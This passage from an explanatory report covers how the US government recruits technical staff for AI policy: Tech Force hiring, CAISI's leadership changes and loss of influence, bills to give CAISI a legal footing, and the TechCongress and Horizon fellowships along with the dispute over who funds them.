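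The delays in 2026 support part of this. Kupor said that agency personnel offices were confused about which rules applied and unused to hiring from a central list. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, blamed federal hiring's preference for veterans, and was temporarily put on leave after posting about it. But the total of 500 shows that the obstacles delayed the programme without stopping it. OPM has not said how many finalists there were, so the programme's failure rate can't be compared with that of the older one.

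OPM has publicly asked for patience with the slow hiring. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW in May that "the government hiring process does take time", and described efforts to get personnel chiefs and senior political officials working more closely so they could settle questions faster. In November a spokesperson told FedScoop that hiring was continuing on a rolling basis, that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the programme would meet its goal. Kupor also plans more drives for particular departments, such as one that began at NASA in March.

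The US Digital Corps meant its fellowships to lead to permanent jobs, while the Tech Force does not necessarily expect people to stay after their two years. LawAI recommends that people who finish their term be eligible for up to three years to move into ordinary federal posts without competing against the public. It also recommends sending some existing officials to work in companies for a year or two, which would give agencies more experienced managers of their own. Neither proposal would stop a president from dismissing fellows during their first term, as happened to the surge's recruits.

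### CAISI's directors

Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute under Biden, announced her departure in early February 2025. The director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had left a few weeks earlier, so neither body had a permanent head when reports of mass dismissals came out.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI. Burns had the technical background that the government is usually said to struggle to attract, but he lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House had him removed, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk relays a similar account from the Washington Post, in which officials asked Burns to resign after realising where he had worked. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder version from its sources, in which the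 Commerce Department selected someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The accounts differ over who made the decision and whether he had properly started, but in all of them the government chose a technical leader who was willing to serve and then reversed its decision.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk. He resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes the Commerce Department as saying that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. A department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary and a new director would follow within weeks. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been at NIST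 for less than a month. In early November CAISI still had no permanent director.

By then the White House had begun to manage CAISI more directly. In about April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report to a White House office informally.

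Frequent leadership changes are especially harmful to a small testing centre. A director who stays three months barely has time to plan a research programme, let alone hire people to carry it out. Burns's removal also discourages candidates from AI companies, because they now have reason to fear losing the job over which company they used to work for.

### Skilled staff with little influence

In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It might have wanted its own model testers for such decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown and that Fall received a briefing on its abilities, but that this made little difference to the outcome.

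People close to the president had more influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos might do to the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that his concerns persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually deal with AI policy. Wiles helped reopen talks with Anthropic. No law required these people or the companies to act on CAISI's findings.

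CAISI's work was also becoming less visible to the public. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why. Without those assessments, outsiders cannot judge the quality of the centre's work or see whether officials followed its advice.

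This is good evidence that recruiting experts does not by itself give a testing body influence, but it does not show that CAISI had all the talent it needed. The system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the UK's AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though AISI's greater resources may explain the difference.

Legal authority, too, is only part of the explanation. AISI cannot compel companies or ministers either, yet it seems to have more influence across government. Transformer attributes some of that influence to personal links, such as Jade Leung's second job in Downing Street. In Washington, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders include Kupor, also has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). However, its leaders have the president's backing.

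For that reason some people see CAISI's move towards the White House as an opportunity. ABC News notes that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The events of June support that argument, since CAISI had test results but the people making the decision were elsewhere.

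The current arrangement brings CAISI closer to political decisions, which could give it more influence but less independence. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury its findings to please the technology industry. CAISI's reports are unpublished, and publishing them would reduce this danger because any official who overruled the testers would have to do so openly.

### Bills to give CAISI a legal footing

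Congress has discussed two bills that would write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee considered the more modest one, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in late June 2026. It would give CAISI's existing duties a legal basis and allow it up to $20 million a year, compared with about $15 million in 2026, a third of which came from a loan. Some lawmakers wanted to authorise much more, but House rules barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that with the bill's funding CAISI could do much the same work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

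The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further. It would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Companies developing the most advanced models would have to use a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and most Democrats found this provision too broad, which all but ended the draft's chances in the 2025–26 Congress. Its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

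Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and powerful computers, while the State Department knows more about diplomacy and the Defense Department knows more about military uses. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of whether to make CAISI a separate agency within Commerce or move it to another office there.

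Giving CAISI a basis in law would make it harder to abolish, and Transformer argues that the added stability might help it recruit. But that alone would not have kept Burns in his post or made the White House listen to CAISI in June. For that, Congress would also have to limit the grounds for removing a director, require test results to be published, or make officials consider them before restricting a model.

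## Fellowships in Congress and federal agencies

Few of the congressional staff who draft bills like the ones on CAISI have a technical background. A member of the House may employ up to 18 permanent staff, split between Washington and the home district, so one aide often handles technology along with several unrelated subjects. Both chambers cap staff pay, and many aides are young and leave within a few years for better-paid work.

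Congress used to have more technical help of its own. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists and engineers wrote long studies for committees. The office closed in 1995 after a new Republican majority cut off its funding as part of a drive to shrink Congress's own budget.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now does some of this work. Its plan for 2027 to 2032 includes technology assessments and reviews of how well AI policies and regulations work, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026). GAO also intends to speed up its hiring of specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity, after many people left its IT unit. But GAO mostly writes reports, and a member of Congress negotiating the wording of a bill may need advice within hours from someone in the office.

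### TechCongress and Horizon

Fellowships place technical experts in congressional offices and federal agencies. An outside organisation recruits and pays the fellow, while the host office directs the work. The US Tech Force differs because agencies pay its recruits.

TechCongress, a nonprofit that works only with Congress, began in 2015 with seed money from the technology investor Reid Hoffman and a Ford Foundation partnership, according to *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks nonprofits. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two later grants of $450,000, and the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* lists one of $250,000.

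The Horizon Fellowship also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. It started as a programme of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Open Philanthropy supported a first class of 15 people working on AI or biosecurity. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, then took over the programme with $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

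Horizon received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, based on the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations, gave $11.8 million (39 per cent). Almost half came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from other donors, so the public cannot easily tell who originally gave it.

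The table compares TechCongress's terms for its 2026 fellows with Horizon's terms for 2027, as given in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The totals come from Georgetown's McCourt School's *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders* and the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026).

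| | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Congress | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks |
| Experience expected | Early-career: 2–6 years. Senior: at least 8 years, including postgraduate study | Junior: under 3 years. Fellow: 3 years or a PhD. Senior: 12 years, with leadership experience |
| Yearly rate of pay | $73,500 or $96,750 | $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000, plus $17,000 for benefits |
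| Length | 10 or 12 months | 6 months for juniors, 12 for others, with a possible second term |
| Fellows so far | 146 since 2015 | More than 80 from 2022 to January 2026, with 35 more due in 2026 |

Horizon selects people through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Its fellows train part-time and remotely for about three months, so they can keep their jobs until they have a placement. This spares them some of the uncertainty of ordinary federal hiring.

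### From application to a bill

Applicants to TechCongress submit essays to a selection board. The organisation wanted up to 20 fellows for 2026, and 16 arrived that January. According to TechCongress's account of the orientation, they spent three weeks learning to write memos, plan hearings and navigate committees. They then met congressional offices at a launch event and interviewed for placements in February and March. Once placed, a fellow reports to a senior staff member, such as a legislative director, and does much the same work as other aides.

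B Cavello took this route into the office of Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, in 2021 and supported his work on algorithmic accountability, which means making companies check automated systems for harmful effects. Wyden and other Democrats introduced a bill on the subject in February 2022, but Congress did not pass it. Cavello later used the work as a case study for the 2026 fellows. Another former fellow, Lacey Strahm, told the same group about working on national data privacy legislation for Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

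Both accounts show that fellows are involved in legislative work, but not which provisions a fellow wrote or whether the office would have produced a worse bill without one.

The clearest claim that a fellowship had lasting influence concerns the House's digital service. In 2020, TechCongress ran a special fellowship to help with digital problems that the pandemic had exposed. In TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), its founder, Travis Moore, said that fellows had piloted a bipartisan proposal for a congressional digital service. The House later set one up, and Georgetown's McCourt School credits the fellowship. That is plausible, since the fellows tested the idea first, but House leaders of both parties already supported the proposal.

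### What happens to fellows afterwards

By December 2025, TechCongress had placed more than 130 people, and 35 former fellows, about a quarter, had become full-time congressional staff. The share who stay in government is probably higher, because this figure leaves out people who went to federal agencies.

Horizon reports that more than 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in "policy and government". That category is much broader and can include think tank researchers, so the figure doesn't give the share who work for the government and isn't directly comparable with TechCongress's quarter.

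Both figures come from the programmes themselves. They are also weak evidence of the fellowships' effect, because applicants willing to spend a year in Washington are already interested in policy and might have entered government anyway. The programmes could learn more by tracking the finalists they turned down. If most of them also entered government, the fellowships would have made less difference than one would infer from the alumni figures.

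The closest thing to an outside assessment of Horizon is Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Founders Pledge is not neutral, since it recommends Horizon to the donors it advises. Even so, it thinks it is too early to judge Horizon's effect on fellows' careers.

### Can fellowships supply technical leaders?

Most fellows are advisers, and many are early in their careers. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 placements for 2026, seven of them senior fellows. Nine of the 15 cover AI. The others work on subjects such as energy, privacy and semiconductors, and one is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernise its procedures. One fellow works for Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the draft Great American AI Act, but the fellow covers consumer protection and privacy.

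"Technologist" is also a loose term. TechCongress said it would consider people from legal and journalism roles in technology for its 2026 class. Horizon has taken historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers, and accepts "deep self-study" as evidence of expertise. One of its AI policy fellows joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee straight from an undergraduate degree in economics, according to Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*. Under Horizon's 2027 rules, someone at that stage would normally go to a think tank.

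Someone who has never trained or tested a large model may struggle to tell whether a company's technical objection to a bill is genuine, though a good analyst can prepare a hearing without an engineering degree.

Other programmes can bring in more established experts. The American Association for the Advancement of Science chose six congressional AI fellows for 2025–26 from more than 230 candidates. One of them, Guenevere Chen, is an associate professor of electrical engineering (Wood, 2025).

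Horizon is now trying to recruit more senior people. Its new senior track is for people with at least 12 years of work experience and extensive leadership experience, and the first group will start in summer 2027. With the benefits stipend, these fellows will receive at least $207,000 a year, more than the 2025 ceiling on the main federal pay scale. Horizon expects them to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. Horizon also runs a separate fellowship that places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

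Higher pay will not necessarily make these fellows managers. A 12-month term, even if renewed, leaves little time to build and run a team, and Congress has hardly any technical teams to manage. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) highlights five fellows who took permanent jobs that year. They include Connor Sandagata, who became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, and Ilona Bodnar, who became a technical policy adviser to a Senate committee.

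Fellowships may still produce leaders over time. TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Seeyew Mo's 2022 placement with Senator Mark Warner. Mo later became an assistant national cyber director at the White House. But fellowships are too slow for a government that needs someone to run a testing centre next month.

### Who may pay a government office's staff

When an agency borrows someone under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, the nonprofit or university that lends the person can keep paying their full salary. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to that person during the assignment.

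The same Act covers executive agencies and certain legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but does not list members' offices, although press accounts often say that it covers congressional fellows. Members' offices rely on House and Senate ethics rules, which permit outside organisations to pay fellows under certain conditions. Under House guidance, for example, a fellowship is mainly educational, and offices should not give fellows work that benefits the sponsor.

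That condition is easy to apply when a drug company sponsors a fellow who then works on drug prices, but harder when a charitable funder badly wants Congress to pass a law from which it makes no money.

### The dispute over outside money

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI companies and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* and called the influence covert.

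Critics objected to the funder's interests as well as its access. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the movement's members fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and critics worried that Open Philanthropy's fellows would steer Congress towards these long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI, as noted in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), the Chronicle of Philanthropy's interview with Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement "a conflict of interest".

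The shortage of technical staff strengthens this objection. If a fellow is the only person in an office who understands AI, nobody there can easily spot slanted advice. Even a sincere fellow can leave out arguments that a different expert would have raised.

The Washington Examiner made a related charge after Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Many effective altruists support restrictions on chip exports. The Examiner also found two Horizon profiles of fellows who had worked on export controls, one at a House committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers those controls. Both fellows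 received offers to stay in government.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows hold a range of political views, and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". It says it does not screen applicants for ideology. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI. Horizon also publishes its fellows' names and placements, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of secrecy. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape the bill.

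TechCongress says that no funder provides more than 20 per cent of its budget or has a say over who becomes a fellow and where they work. In a statement for job applicants, it describes its standard of independence as higher than that of other congressional fellowships. InfluenceWatch doubts that TechCongress is truly nonpartisan, partly because Moore used to work for a Democrat. The 2026 placements are fairly balanced, with eight fellows in Democratic offices, six in Republican ones and one at a committee listed without a party.

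However, the two organisations are financially linked. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists a $240,000 grant from Horizon to TechCongress. The grant is consistent with TechCongress's 20 per cent limit, but it means that some of the more independent programme's funding came from the more controversial one.

The evidence establishes that Horizon's funders paid for access to important offices, but not that they told fellows what to do there. The Examiner's case about Banks rests largely on timing, and many Republicans favoured tougher chip controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. The GAIN AI Act is mixed evidence for the claim that fellows serve the AI industry, since it would help American AI developers buy chips but could reduce Nvidia's foreign sales.

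Horizon's replies are also incomplete. A programme can avoid asking about ideology and still attract mostly people who share its founders' concerns. Host offices choose their fellows and can ignore the fellows' advice, but they choose from people Horizon has already selected.

Public funding would avoid much of this dispute. Congress has already created the Technology and National Security Fellowship, a joint programme with the Defense Department that brings in recent science and engineering graduates. Moore told the House committee that the fellowship's creators had modelled it on TechCongress. According to the Hewlett Foundation, TechCongress ultimately aims to get both parties to hire their own technical staff, whom taxpayers would then pay instead of foundations.
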